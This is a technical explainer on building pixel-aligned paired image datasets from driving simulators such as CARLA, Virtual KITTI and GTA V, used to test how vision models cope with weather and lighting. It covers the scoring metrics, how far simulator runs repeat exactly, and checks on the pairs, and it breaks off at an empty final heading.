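# Driving simulators as sources of paired images for testing the robustness of vision models

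## What is a paired driving dataset?

A paired driving dataset is a collection of street images in which each scene appears at least twice under different conditions, such as sun and rain, or day and night. Researchers use these datasets mainly to measure how well the vision models of self-driving cars perform in poor light and bad weather. Some datasets consist of photographs from repeated drives along one route. Others come from driving simulators and video games, which can render the same street again with a lower sun or thicker fog without changing anything else.

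A driving simulator can draw the same street corner at noon and at night, from the same camera, with a parked van, two waiting cars and a pedestrian stepping off the kerb in exactly the same positions. Suppose a segmentation model, which assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel, labels the pedestrian correctly in the noon image but as road in the night image. Only the light differs between the two images, so the change of light caused the error. One pair does not show which part of that change was responsible, because at nightfall the simulator darkens the sky, turns on street lamps and removes shadows all at once. It also does not show that the model would miss a pedestrian on a real street at night, because simulated images differ from photographs.

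Now suppose the two images are photographs taken three weeks apart, one by day and one at night, and the model detects a person only in the first. It may have missed someone in the dark, or nobody may have been there. Even if a human annotator confirms that someone stands in the night photograph, it is a different person, perhaps farther away or half hidden by a van, whom the model might also have missed at noon. Averaging over more photographs removes random differences, but if fewer people are out at night, that difference remains. *PairedGTA* (Chianese, Rossolini et al., 2026) gives this problem as the reason for generating pairs with a game, since the camera position, traffic and occlusions on a revisited street change along with the weather, and a drop in performance then has several possible causes.

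### The tasks and their scores

Three tasks come up again and again in this literature. In semantic segmentation the model labels every pixel, and the usual score is intersection over union (IoU). For the class "person", count the pixels that the model rightly labels as person (true positives, TP), those it wrongly labels as person (false positives, FP) and the person pixels it misses (false negatives, FN). Then

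IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

If a pedestrian covers 100 pixels and the model marks 90 pixels as person, 70 of them correctly, the IoU is 70 / (70 + 20 + 30), or about 0.58. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) adds up these counts over the whole test set, leaves out pixels that the annotators marked as void, and averages the resulting IoU over 19 classes. Many of the models that researchers later test in simulators were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from 50 mostly German cities.

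The score favors objects that cover more pixels, which matters for pedestrians. Suppose one person near the camera covers 9,000 pixels and another far away covers 1,000, and the model labels the near one perfectly but misses the far one. The IoU is 0.90, although the model missed half the people. Cordts and colleagues therefore also report a version that weights each pixel by the average object size in its class divided by the size of the object it belongs to. With an average of 5,000 pixels, both pedestrians count equally and the score falls to 0.50.

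Object detection requires less detail, only a box around each object with a class and a confidence. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps a true box sufficiently, again measured by IoU. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. The score for the whole detector is mean average precision (mAP). *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (Henderson and Ferrari, 2016) describes the steps for calculating it. The procedure sorts the boxes of one class by confidence and goes down the list, computing precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far) at each step. It then plots precision against recall, replaces each precision with the highest precision at that recall or beyond, and takes the area under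 the curve.

Suppose there are four real cars and the detector predicts four boxes, of which the first, third and fourth are correct. Recall rises from 0.25 to 0.50 to 0.75 but never reaches 1, because the detector missed one car. The filled-in precision is 1 over the first quarter of the recall axis and 0.75 over the next two, so the average precision is 0.25 + 0.1875 + 0.1875 = 0.625. If the average precision for pedestrians is 0.375, the mean over the two classes (mAP) is 0.50. A reported mAP has to specify the required overlap. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) explains that mAP@50 requires an IoU of 0.5, while mAP@50:95 averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The shifted box above passes four of the ten.

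Tracking requires a model to find the objects in each video frame and keep the same identity number on each object from frame to frame. The most common score has been multi-object tracking accuracy (MOTA), which is one minus the ratio of errors (misses, false alarms and identity switches) to true boxes. For example, if two cars are each visible for ten frames, there are 20 true boxes, and a tracker with three misses, one false alarm and one identity switch scores 1 − 5/20 = 0.75.

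Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020) argue in *HOTA* that the tracking metric MOTA rewards detection far more than keeping identities consistent. Suppose a tracker boxes two cars perfectly in all ten frames of a video but swaps their identities halfway through. MOTA counts two identity switches and gives a score of 0.90, though each identity number is on the wrong car for half the video. Their replacement metric, HOTA, is the geometric mean of a detection score and an association score. Here those scores are 1 and 1/3, so HOTA is 0.58. Much of the older simulator work reports MOTA, and a high MOTA in those papers is weak evidence that the tracker kept identities consistent.

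### How a game engine draws a street

A game engine is software, such as Unreal Engine or Unity, that simulates a 3D world and draws it as images. It stores each object as a mesh of small triangles, with a material that sets its colour, texture and shininess. To draw a frame, the engine places the objects in the world, calculates the position of each triangle's corners relative to the camera, and projects the corners onto a flat picture, where distant objects appear smaller. It discards whatever falls outside the view. Next it finds the pixels that each triangle covers (rasterization) and computes a colour for each pixel from the material and the lights. In the simplest lighting model, a surface that squarely faces the sun gets full sunlight, one tilted by 60 degrees gets half, and one turned away gets only the general glow of the sky. Finally, where several triangles cover the same pixel,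 a depth test keeps the nearest, so a van in front of a pedestrian can hide the pedestrian's legs. David Bernstein of James Madison University lists these stages in the same order in his course notes.

The lights affect only the colours. The objects' shapes and the camera determine which object each pixel shows, so moving the sun doesn't change the outlines. Rain is a partial exception, because drops drawn as particles cover what lies behind them.

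The same machinery can produce labels. Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*, drew every moment of their virtual streets four times: once realistically, once as a map of distances, once with the lighting off and a unique flat colour on each object of interest, and once to record how each pixel moves between frames. The flat-colour image is the ground truth for segmentation, meaning the correct labels that a model's predictions are checked against. Their pipeline produced five to eight frames a second on a desktop computer, whereas people took more than an hour and a half to label and check a single photograph for Cityscapes.

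### Unpaired, coarsely paired, pixel-aligned

Many bad-weather datasets are unpaired. Foggy Driving has 101 labelled foggy photographs and BDD100K has 345 labelled night images for segmentation, but neither includes a matching clear-day image of each scene. Researchers can use such datasets to show that a model scores worse on foggy images than on clear ones taken elsewhere, but the streets, cities and cameras may also differ.

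The best-known coarsely paired set is ACDC (2021). To make it, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool drove through Switzerland in fog, rain, snow and darkness, repeated each route in clear daylight, and matched frames from the two drives by GPS position. Each of the 4,006 labelled bad-condition images therefore has a clear-daylight partner from, in their words, "approximately the same viewpoint". The traffic differs between paired images, and in some pairs the camera mounting does too, because the camera sat in front of the windshield at night and in clear weather but behind it in fog, rain and snow.

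Small offsets in camera position have large effects on the image. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves one metre sideways, a pedestrian ten metres away shifts by 100 pixels, about twice the pedestrian's width, while a building fifty metres away shifts by only 20. No single shift of the image can therefore realign both. Sakaridis and colleagues could accept these offsets because they wanted the clear images mainly to help annotators label murky regions and to support training methods that need only a rough match.

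In a pixel-aligned (or exactly paired) dataset, each pixel position shows the same point of the same object in every version of the scene. A pedestrian's left shoulder may be black in the night version, but it occupies the same pixels, so one label map serves all the versions. *LiDSeg* (2026), which proposes a segmentation method for bad weather, calls such pairs nearly impossible to photograph, because nobody can record the same moment of moving traffic in both clear and bad weather. Some real photographs come close. WeatherProof, a set of more than 174,000 images, pairs clear and degraded views of nearly the same scene, according to *A Robust Semantic Segmentation Pipeline for the CVPR 2026 8th UG2+ Challenge* (2026). But its ten classes, which include tree, road, stone and sky, leave out cars and people, whose movement makes street photographs hard to pair.

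Exact pairs of street scenes with traffic mostly come from software. CARLA is an open driving simulator from 2017. *WeatherSeg* (2026), another segmentation method, uses it for its precise control over weather and lighting. GTA V is a commercial video game with a large, detailed city. Chianese and colleagues control it through third-party tools and get no ground-truth labels from it. To make the Virtual KITTI dataset, Gaidon and colleagues rebuilt five recorded driving videos from Karlsruhe in Unity, with a virtual camera following the real camera's path, and then rendered each one again with changes in weather, light or camera angle.

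Chianese and colleagues write the idea as a formula:

X(k,i) = R(S_k, c_i).

Here R is the renderer, the part of the engine that draws the image. S_k is the scene descriptor of scene k, the stored record of what must stay fixed: the camera pose, the static layout, and the identity and position of each vehicle and pedestrian. The condition c_i specifies time of day, illumination, cloud, rain and fog. X(k,i) is the resulting image. Their own set has more than 100 locations and nine conditions (day, sunset and night, each in sun, rain and fog), so k runs past 100 and i runs from 1 to 9. Two images with the same k and different i form a pair. They call the difference between the two images a photometric shift, a change in light or weather that leaves geometry and contents the same.

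Anything left out of the scene state S can change between renders. A pedestrian's stride belongs in S because if the legs are apart in one image and together in the next, the pixels around them no longer correspond. Street lamps that switch on at dusk belong in the condition c because lit lamps are part of the night condition.

The division between S and c also depends on the question. To test an adversarial object (a patch, poster or surface pattern designed to make a vision model fail), the experimenter fixes the weather in S and uses c to indicate whether the object is present. Some Virtual KITTI variations turn the camera 15 degrees to one side, which puts the camera angle in c. Those images are still controlled, since only the camera angle changed, but they are not pixel-aligned.

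"Paired" can also mean that each image comes with other data from the same moment, and dataset titles do not always make clear which meaning applies. CARLA-MWRS, a 2026 road-segmentation dataset, is described on Hugging Face as a paired benchmark. It contains 3,600 samples from CARLA, split equally among clear day, clear night, foggy night and rainy foggy night. Each colour image is paired with its own depth map, surface directions, road mask and camera data. For example, the sample Town06_HeavyFoggyNight_000646 exists in six forms, all of the same foggy moment. The description does not mention a clear-day image of that moment with the same cars in the same places, which a robustness test would need.

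### Training on rendered images, and testing on them

Rendered images (images drawn by an engine) serve two purposes. The older and more common one is training. Labels from an engine take little work to produce, so researchers train a model on rendered streets and then test it on real photographs. In 2021, Sakaridis and colleagues complained that most work on adapting segmentation models to new surroundings had been tested only this way, by adapting models from the rendered datasets GTA5 and SYNTHIA to the real photographs in Cityscapes.

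Gaidon and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind, testing two trackers on seven real videos. The first tracker reached a MOTA of 64.3% when trained only on the five rendered clones, 71.9% when trained only on the five real originals, and 76.7% when trained on the clones and then the originals. For the second tracker, adding the clones to the real training videos raised MOTA only from 78.1% to 78.7%.

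Pairs can also help in training by showing a model which differences to ignore. On WeatherProof, the 2026 challenge entry raised its mean IoU from 0.69 to 0.79 by training on the degraded images as well as the clear ones. However, this comparison does not show that the pairing itself helped, because unpaired bad-weather images might have helped as much.

Researchers also use rendered images to test models trained on real photographs. Chianese and colleagues, for example, take models trained on Cityscapes and test them on their game scenes. The practice is now common enough that *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) lists simulators, along with generative models, among the usual sources of bad-weather test images.

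Training and testing place different demands on the renderer. Crude images can still be useful for training, and a final test on real photographs shows whether they were. A test on rendered images lacks that check, so if the engine draws fog badly, the score will be inaccurate and the error can't be detected from the score alone. Gaidon and colleagues knew of no earlier systematic study of testing on rendered images, and they cloned real videos so that they could run the same trackers on each recording and its copy.

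## How does a driving simulator render one scene under many conditions?

To show the same scene twice, the simulator has to put every car, pedestrian and camera in exactly the same place both times. It can take the positions from a recording of real traffic, replay positions saved during an earlier simulation, run the simulation again from the same start, or pause the scene and change only the weather. Virtual KITTI, the 2016 simulated copy of five driving videos from Karlsruhe, is the simplest case because it takes its positions from real traffic.

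### Virtual KITTI

Gaidon and colleagues picked five videos from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings: a crowded city street, a road leading to a busy junction, a junction filmed by a stationary camera, a long forest road with strong shadows, and a motorway. The recording car had logged its position by GPS and its orientation with motion sensors, and annotators had drawn 3D boxes around the cars in its laser scans. The team used these data to calculate where each car was in each frame and put a virtual car there. They laid the main roads along the camera's path, placed side roads, trees and buildings by hand, and adjusted the sun until the shadows and brightness resembled the real video. Each virtual world took only about one person-day to build because Unity's online store sells ready-made models.

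They then rendered every clone in seven variations. Two turn the camera right or left, two change the time of day to early morning or just before sunset, and three change the weather to overcast, fog or heavy rain. The clones and variations together have about 17,000 frames. Since the recording fixes each car's position in each frame, Unity doesn't have to simulate any driving, and the cars' positions are the same in every version.

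The renderer makes four passes over each moment. The depth pass reuses the distances that the engine already stored for its depth test. To compute optical flow (how far each pixel's content has moved since the last frame), the engine projects each surface point twice, once with the old positions of the object and camera and once with the new ones. If a point on a car moves from column 400 to column 412, its horizontal flow is 12 pixels.

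Fog can hide objects that are still marked in the labels. In the usual model of fog, an object's contrast is multiplied by e^(−βd) over a distance d. With β at 0.03 per metre, a car 100 metres away keeps 5% of its contrast, yet its pixels are still labelled as car. Gaidon and colleagues therefore used the formula that drew the fog to calculate how visible each object was. With this number, an experimenter can choose not to penalize a tracker for missing an invisible car. But if those cars are excluded only in fog, the two conditions are scored on different sets of cars, which undoes part of the benefit of pairing.

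### CARLA's weather settings

The open simulator CARLA generates its own traffic, and its weather is a set of numbers that the user can change. Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, list 14 of them, with the ranges they used to make clear, foggy, rainy and night-time images. The most important are:

| Setting | Clear | Fog | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
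| Cloudiness | 0–30 | 10–60 | 30–90 | 0–40 |
| Fog density | 0–0.1 | 20–40 | 0–7 | 5–15 |
| Precipitation | 0–0.1 | 0–7 | 60–100 | 0–0.1 |
| Precipitation deposits (puddles) | 0–0.1 | 10–30 | 50–90 | 0–20 |
| Wetness | 0–10 | 60–100 | 0–40 | 0–60 |
| Wind intensity | 0–20 | 0–10 | 30–100 | 0–20 |
| Sun altitude (degrees) | 30–90 | 30–90 | 30–90 | −90 to −45 |
| Sun azimuth (degrees) | 0–360 | 0–360 | 0–360 | 0–360 |

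For each condition they drew every value at random from its range. The azimuth, the sun's compass direction, covers the full circle in every column, so a clear image and its foggy partner can have the sun on opposite sides. The foggy road is also much wetter. This variety suited their purpose of training a model to turn clear photographs into bad-weather ones. Measuring the effect of fog alone requires keeping all the other clear-weather values and changing only the fog settings.

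CARLA 0.9.12, released in 2021, came with 14 weather presets, which combine noon or sunset with seven kinds of weather. None of them was foggy or at night, but users could set such conditions themselves, since CARLA's release history lists a night mode from March 2020. For snow, however, Shapiro and colleagues noted in 2025 that CARLA did not include any of the plugins available for Unreal Engine, so they made their snowy images with an image generator.

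They used the older of CARLA's two engines. CARLA's *release 0.10.0* (2024) moved the simulator from Unreal Engine 4.26 to 5.5, but both versions were expected to coexist for some time. Nine months later, *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) announced an upgrade to the 4.26 version, so a dataset made in 2025 may come from either engine. The current release is CARLA 1.0, which runs on Unreal Engine 5.8 according to CARLA's documentation. TIER IV (2026), which develops the open driving software Autoware, announced in November 2026 that it had contributed to Autoware support in this release. The opening page of the 1.0 documentation mentions weather without naming its types, so anyone planning tests in snow would need to check the settings first.

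### Keeping time

A game engine advances a simulation in small time steps. In many games the length of a step depends on how long the previous frame took, which keeps play smooth on slow computers but makes the outcome depend on the computer's speed. Suppose a car accelerates from rest at 2 m/s², and at each step the engine updates the speed, then moves the car at the new speed. After one second the car has travelled 1.10 metres with steps of 0.1 seconds, but 1.05 metres with steps of 0.05 seconds. If fog takes longer to draw than clear air, the car ends up in a different position in the foggy version than in the clear one.

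A fixed time step removes this difference. For CARLA, *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) suggests a small step, such as 0.05 seconds, and synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for the user's program before each step. Without synchronous mode, sensor data and commands can arrive out of order, and a camera image may come from a different moment than the label map saved with it.

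### Replay, rerun or freeze

Shapiro and colleagues simulated random traffic in clear weather while CARLA logged what every vehicle and pedestrian did. They then read the poses (positions and orientations) from the log and replayed the same drive in fog, in rain and at night. Replay puts the cars at their logged positions, so small differences in the physics can't add up over the drive. It also produces whole videos, which tracking requires. However, a replay can only restore what the log contains. If the log stores a pedestrian's position and heading but not the phase of the walk, the stride may differ between versions.

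Another option is to rerun the simulation with the same seed, the number that determines the simulator's random choices. A rerun can restore everything, including the pedestrian's stride, without a log, but only if every calculation gives the same result again and the weather doesn't affect how anyone drives. If a vision model is steering one of the cars, it may brake later in fog, and from then on the two scenes differ.

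Freezing the scene avoids both problems for a single moment. The experimenter stops all movement, renders the image, changes the light or weather and renders again, without having to put anything back in place. Rain still needs time to fill the air, and a camera with automatic exposure needs several frames to adjust to the dark. The experimenter must also check that pausing the cars pauses everything else, such as walking animations and swaying branches. For a video, the software has to stop at every frame and render it under all the conditions before moving on, which is slow but keeps errors from building up between the versions.

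### Same moment or only the same place?

Several CARLA datasets cover many conditions, but not all of them show the same moment in each.

In *Leveraging Contrastive Learning for Semantic Segmentation with Consistent Labels Across Varying Appearances*, Montalvo, Alcover-Couso and colleagues (2024) aimed to make exact pairs. They restarted the simulation with the same seed for noon, sunset, night and fog. The seed determined the vehicles, pedestrians, object placement and cameras. The dataset has nearly 5,000 layouts in four versions each, or almost 20,000 images, with 16 labelled classes. All four versions of a layout share one label map, which saves space, but if a car moves between two runs, the map is wrong for at least one image.

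*SELMA* (Testolina, Barbato and colleagues, 2023) has far more conditions. It adds night and two strengths of fog to CARLA 0.9.12, giving 27 combinations of three times of day and nine kinds of weather. The team placed a car with 24 sensors at 30,909 points, four metres apart, in eight virtual towns. At each point, the simulator created new traffic around the car, scattered pedestrians on the pavements, ran for one second and then recorded data from all the sensors. The team repeated this for every condition, letting the traffic vary, so the noon and night images from one point show the same buildings but different cars and people. In this report's terms, SELMA is coarsely paired, although its viewpoints match far better than those of repeated real drives.

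Testers could still use part of SELMA for exact comparisons by scoring only the pixels where two images from the same point have the same label and depth. At those pixels, both images probably show the same piece of road or wall. This would measure how night affects the recognition of buildings and roads, but it would leave out most cars and pedestrians, which matter most for safety.

*SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset for studying how a model's performance falls as conditions move further from those in its training data. It varies cloud, rain, fog and time of day, either in discrete steps or continuously. When fog slowly thickens during a drive, the clear and foggy frames come from different moments, with the car in different places. SHIFT also varies the number of vehicles and pedestrians, so a lower score in one part of the dataset may come from crowding as well as weather.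 A tester should treat its conditions as sampled rather than paired, unless the logs of two recordings show the same traffic.

| Dataset | Conditions | Same moment in each condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual KITTI | Clone and seven variations | Yes, though two variations turn the camera |
| Montalvo and colleagues | Noon, sunset, night, fog | Yes by design, through reruns with one seed |
| Shapiro and colleagues | Clear, fog, rain, night | Yes by design, through replay |
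| SELMA | 27 | No, same place with new traffic |
| SHIFT | Discrete and continuous changes | Assume not |

### Why a rerun can differ

Keeping the scene the same across conditions depends on determinism, which means that a simulation repeated from the same start with the same inputs gives the same result. Game engines don't guarantee determinism, because players don't need it. Chance and colleagues examined the possible causes of nondeterminism.

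People often suspect rounding errors when a simulation gives different results on repeated runs. If a computer adds 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3, it gets 0.6000000000000001, but if it adds 0.2 and 0.3 first, it gets 0.6. Chance and colleagues point out that rounding alone doesn't make a simulation unrepeatable, because the same program on the same machine makes the same error each time if it adds the numbers in the same order. The order can change when an engine divides its work among several processor cores or hands it to the graphics processor, because tasks can then finish at different times in different runs. Other programs on the computer can also interrupt the simulator at different moments.

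Some differences between runs come from the engine's own rules. Pedestrians in CARLA find their way with a search method called A*, and if it breaks ties between equally good steps at random, a pedestrian may take a different route in the next run. Random numbers without a fixed seed have similar effects, and a memory fault can flip a single bit during a very long run. Texture loading speed also matters for vision tests, because a wall whose detailed texture loads late in one run looks blurred in that image and sharp in the other.

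To measure the effect, the team built a T-junction in CARLA 0.9.6 with cars and pedestrians on fixed routes. They ran six scenarios 1,000 times each, in synchronous mode with a fixed step of 0.05 seconds, and logged every position ten times per simulated second. During the runs, other software loaded the processor and graphics card at levels from 0 to 95%. For each scenario, they report the largest standard deviation of position across the runs for any car or pedestrian at any moment.

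They chose a tolerance of 1 cm because a metre would be too coarse to tell a collision from a near miss. For paired images, the error in pixels matters more. An object at distance Z that moves sideways by ΔX shifts in the image by f × ΔX / Z, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f at 1,000 and the object 20 metres away, 59 cm becomes 1,000 × 0.59 / 20 = 29.5 pixels, and 1 cm becomes 0.5 pixels. The table converts their results this way, assuming the whole error is sideways.

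| Scenario | Deviation, all runs | Shift at 20 m | Deviation, load up to 75% and before any collision | Shift at 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 1.5 px | 0.7 cm | 0.35 px |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 15.5 px | 0.98 cm | 0.49 px |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 3.5 px | 0.05 cm | 0.03 px |
| Car hits pedestrian | 59 cm | 29.5 px | negligible | 0 px |
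| Pedestrians only, with or without collision | negligible | 0 px | negligible | 0 px |

A car 1.8 metres wide, seen from behind at 20 metres, is 90 pixels wide. Suppose a model labels this car perfectly in the foggy image, but the experimenter scores it against the label map of the clear image, where the car is 29.5 pixels to the side. The two outlines overlap by 60.5 pixels and together cover 119.5, so the IoU is 0.51, and fog would appear to have halved the model's accuracy. With a shift of half a pixel, the IoU is 0.99. If the car ahead is instead 59 cm farther along its lane, its width shrinks only from 90 pixels to about 87, so cars crossing the view cause most of the mismatch.

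CARLA stayed within the 1 cm tolerance only when the load was 75% or less and the run ended at the first collision. After a car hit a pedestrian, even a second, uninvolved car began to deviate about five seconds later. Raising the simulator's priority over other programs reduced the deviations at high load but did not eliminate them, and Unreal Engine's own settings for more deterministic behaviour made no significant difference. The load limit matters for image datasets because rendering images is itself a heavy load. SELMA's colour cameras, for example, rendered at 5,120 by 2,560 pixels before the team reduced the images to a quarter of that width and height.

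Even a standard deviation below 1 cm does not guarantee that a particular pair of images is aligned. In an early trial by Chance and colleagues, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than about 10 cm. If three runs are displaced by exactly 10 cm in the same direction and the others agree, the standard deviation is about 0.55 cm, which is within the tolerance. But an image from one of those three runs is shifted by 5 pixels at 20 metres relative to an image from any of the others.

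These figures apply to reruns. A replay like that of Shapiro and colleagues takes the cars' positions from the log, so most of the causes above should have little effect on them.

### What has changed in CARLA since

Version 0.9.6 dates from July 2019. According to CARLA's release history, the Traffic Manager, which drives the background cars, gained a deterministic mode in December 2020. CARLA (2021) then claimed that physics in version 0.9.12 was fully deterministic in synchronous mode. If that is true, collisions should no longer cause the largest errors seen in the 2021 study. A later entry in CARLA's *Releases* reports a fix for a bug that had made the Traffic Manager non-deterministic in hybrid mode, which turns off physics for some cars to save time.

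According to the notes for CARLA's *Release 0.10.0*, the simulator's physics moved from PhysX to Chaos. The measurements on version 0.9.6 and the 2021 claim about version 0.9.12 cannot be carried over to the new system, so anyone who makes pairs by rerunning CARLA 1.0 should measure the deviation on their own computer. Chance and colleagues describe a method for this, which is to repeat a scenario under one setting at a time, log every position, increase the number of runs tenfold until the result is stable, and look at the largest deviation instead of the average.

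### Checking the pairs

The easiest way to check a paired dataset is to render the same scene twice under the same condition, such as clear weather. The two images should be identical. If they differ, the simulator has introduced unintended variation. The change in a model's output between the two clear images then shows how much of its change in fog might come from that variation rather than from the fog.

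The next check compares label maps across conditions. It should use instance labels, which give every object its own number, because class labels can hide a mistake. For example, one parked car can shift in front of another while the pixels are still labeled "car".

Depth maps reveal errors that labels do not show. If the car ahead is 59 cm farther away, its outline hardly changes, but its depth rises from 20 to 20.59 metres. This check works in any weather because the simulator calculates depth from the shapes of the objects. Testolina and colleagues note that fog and rain do not change their depth maps.

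The label and depth maps can match even when the images differ in more than weather. If the simulator picks a car's paint at random, the car may be red in the clear image and grey in the foggy one. A grey car is harder to see in fog, so the vision model would seem more sensitive to fog than it is. Comparing each vehicle's logged model and colour would reveal this, as would an extra render with the textures on and the lighting off.

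The experimenter should discard the pairs that fail, since a good average can hide a few bad ones. Other people can repeat the checks only if they have the necessary files. Montalvo and colleagues saved the configuration files for recreating each scene. But according to the Hugging Face page for CARLA-MWRS, the road dataset from 2026, the release leaves out the exact CARLA build and the scripts that generated the drives, and nobody can reproduce identical pixels without them.

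### Changes that come with the condition

Even perfectly aligned images can differ in more than the named condition. In CARLA, for example, the lights switch on automatically when the sun sets, although users can turn this off through a function listed in the release notes. Night images with and without lamps pose different problems for a model, and comparing the two shows how much the lamps help. Headlights also add bright spots where the day image shows a dark car front.

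Shadows and reflections change a pixel's appearance without changing its label. A low sun casts long shadows across the road, and a wet road reflects the cars above it, but the correct label for those pixels is still "road". If a model labels a reflection as a car, the error is due to the wet road, not misaligned images.

SELMA's virtual cameras also alter the image through automatic exposure, lens flare, bloom (a glow around bright lights) and random grain. With automatic exposure, one bright lamp can darken the rest of the picture and so affect the model's output on a pedestrian far from the lamp. Random grain makes two renders differ even when nothing else has changed. Real cameras have similar effects, which is a reason to leave them on when testing how a model would handle a night drive. To measure the effect of darkness alone, the experimenter has to fix the exposure and switch off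 the grain in both images.

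## How are paired images obtained from GTA V?

CARLA lets researchers control the weather, but someone has to build its towns, and a convincing street needs shop fronts, road markings, rubbish bins and people who walk naturally. Richter, Hayder and Koltun (2017) argue in *Playing for Benchmarks* that creating this content is the main obstacle to large-scale realism. Open game engines already offered the latest rendering techniques, but no open virtual world came close to the size and detail of a commercial game. GTA V, released in 2013, has a whole city with suburbs, countryside, traffic and pedestrians, and can render rain, fog and snow.

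Richter and colleagues also showed online workers pairs of images from different datasets and asked which looked more realistic. With eight seconds to look, the workers chose GTA V over Virtual KITTI in 75% of comparisons and over SYNTHIA, another rendered dataset, in 94%. They chose Cityscapes photographs over GTA V in 89%. The test did not include CARLA, and simulators have changed since 2017, so these results don't show that GTA V still looks more realistic than the alternatives.

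GTA V's source code is secret, but researchers have found two ways to work without it. They can record what the game sends to the graphics card, which yields accurate labels, or control the game through scripts, which lets them produce paired images.

### Recording what the game sends to the graphics card

A game draws its images by sending commands to the graphics card through a software library such as Direct3D, which it loads when it starts. In *Playing for Data*, Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016) replaced this library with a wrapper that offers the same functions, copies each command and passes it on to the real library, so the game runs as usual. They used a modified version of RenderDoc, a graphics debugging tool, which saved every 40th frame during play, along with everything needed to redraw it.

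The commands refer to meshes, textures (the pictures stretched over the meshes) and shaders (small programs that run on the graphics card and compute positions or colours), but they don't identify anything as a car or a road. The team therefore drew each saved frame a second time with their own shader, which wrote three numbers into every pixel to identify its mesh, texture and original shader. Pixels with the same three numbers form a patch, such as part of a car's bodywork.

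All three numbers are useful because each alone can be ambiguous. One mesh may contain both a building and the pavement beside it, and cars and trucks may share a texture. A combination of all three numbers almost always belongs to one type of object.

The game gives its meshes and textures new identification numbers each time it starts. To recognize them across sessions, the team calculated a fingerprint, or hash, from the contents of each one, so the same brick texture has the same fingerprint in every recording.

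After that, a person only has to click on a patch and choose a class. The software copies the label to every patch with the same combination in all the other frames. If the annotator labels a lamp post in one frame and the same combination appears in 500 others, all 500 get the label, even where the post is too far away for a person to recognize. The software also derives rules from the labels. Once enough patches with a certain mesh are labeled "car", it applies that label to the mesh's other patches, whatever their texture. It found 2,295 such rules.

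Labelling 24,966 frames took 49 hours, or about seven seconds per frame, compared with 90 minutes for a Cityscapes photograph. Richter and colleagues estimate that older methods would have taken at least 12 person-years. The effort per frame fell steeply, since the first frame started with no labels but 98.7% of the frames were already more than 90% labelled when the annotator reached them. Computer processing took longer than annotation, at about 30 seconds per frame, or 208 hours for the whole set on one machine.

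In 2017, Richter and colleagues removed this delay by rewriting the game's shaders while it was running, so that the game output identification numbers and depth for every pixel at normal video speed. They also separated individual objects, which the 2016 labels did not do. A game positions and orients each object using a table of numbers called a transformation matrix, which all parts of the object share. Grouping the patches by matrix therefore separates one parked car from the next. It also helps determine the class of a part that appears on different kinds of objects. If buses and trucks use the same wheel, the wheel takes the class of most of the other patches on its vehicle.

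### Why these recordings are not paired

The 2017 dataset has 254,064 labelled frames in five conditions: overcast day, sunset, rain, snow and night. The team collected them while driving, riding and walking 184 kilometres through the game. The day and night frames come from different moments of play and show different traffic and often different streets.

This makes the scores hard to interpret. The team tested two segmentation models. One had a mean IoU of 57.3% by day and 57.8% at night, and the other had 73.6% by day and 70.3% at night. The first model may be unaffected by darkness, or the night recordings may have contained easier streets by chance.

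A wrapper receives the drawing commands only after the game has set the position of every car and pedestrian, so it can't recreate the same moment at night by itself. The experimenter has to make the game restore the scene and change the clock.

### Controlling the game with scripts

Script Hook V is a library that lets plugins call GTA V's scripting functions. Players use it to modify the game, and researchers use it to control the camera, weather and time of day.

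*G2D* (Doan, Jawaid and colleagues, 2018), an early research tool of this kind, stores a camera path and follows it again under other conditions. The user can choose clear weather, rain or snow, and noon or 11 p.m. The file for a path lists the camera's position and rotation at every frame, so the viewpoint is the same on each pass. The user can also set the amount of traffic, from none to the normal level, but the tool does not save where each car is. It should therefore produce nearly exact pairs of an empty street, but when there is traffic, the buildings match and the cars and people do not.

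PairedGTA, the 2026 framework, adds control over individual objects. Its main Python program chooses the location, objects and conditions, and uses the Python interface VPilot to communicate with DeepGTAV, a plugin that runs inside the game. According to *DeepGTAV*'s instructions, a Start message sets the location, hour and weather, a Config message changes these settings later, a Commands message steers the car, and a Stop message returns the game to normal play. The plugin sends back the images and any requested data, such as a list of nearby vehicles. The framework uses Script Hook V directly for changes these messages don't cover.

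The framework makes each group of images in three stages.

The program picks a random point on the game's map, in the city or some outlying areas, away from water. It places a car with a camera there and removes anything the game had put nearby. The scene starts as a sunny day.

**Placing the objects.** Next the program adds between zero and three objects, such as cars, motorcycles and pedestrians. It chooses positions near the camera car, on the road or the pavement depending on the type of object. Any two objects j and l, at positions q_j and q_l, must satisfy

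‖q_j − q_l‖ ≥ d_min,

which means that the distance between them must be at least d_min. Suppose d_min is 5 metres and a car stands at (0, 0). A pedestrian at (3, 3) would be 4.2 metres away, which is too close, but one at (4, 4) would be 5.7 metres away, which is allowed. The rule prevents overlapping objects, though a car can still hide a pedestrian from the camera. In a paired dataset this does little harm, because the car hides the same part of the pedestrian in every version.

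The program then saves the finished scene as the scene descriptor.

For each of the nine combinations of light and weather, the program resets the location and camera, applies that combination, adds the objects again from the descriptor and captures the image.

The framework rebuilds the scene nine times instead of freezing it once and changing the weather, and something could move with each rebuild. Chianese and colleagues do not list walking animations among the descriptor's contents, so a tester who needs exact outlines should check whether a pedestrian's legs are in the same position in all nine images. The published dataset does not include the descriptor, so someone who has only the images can't return to the same scene to add a tenth condition, such as snow.

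### Scale and cost

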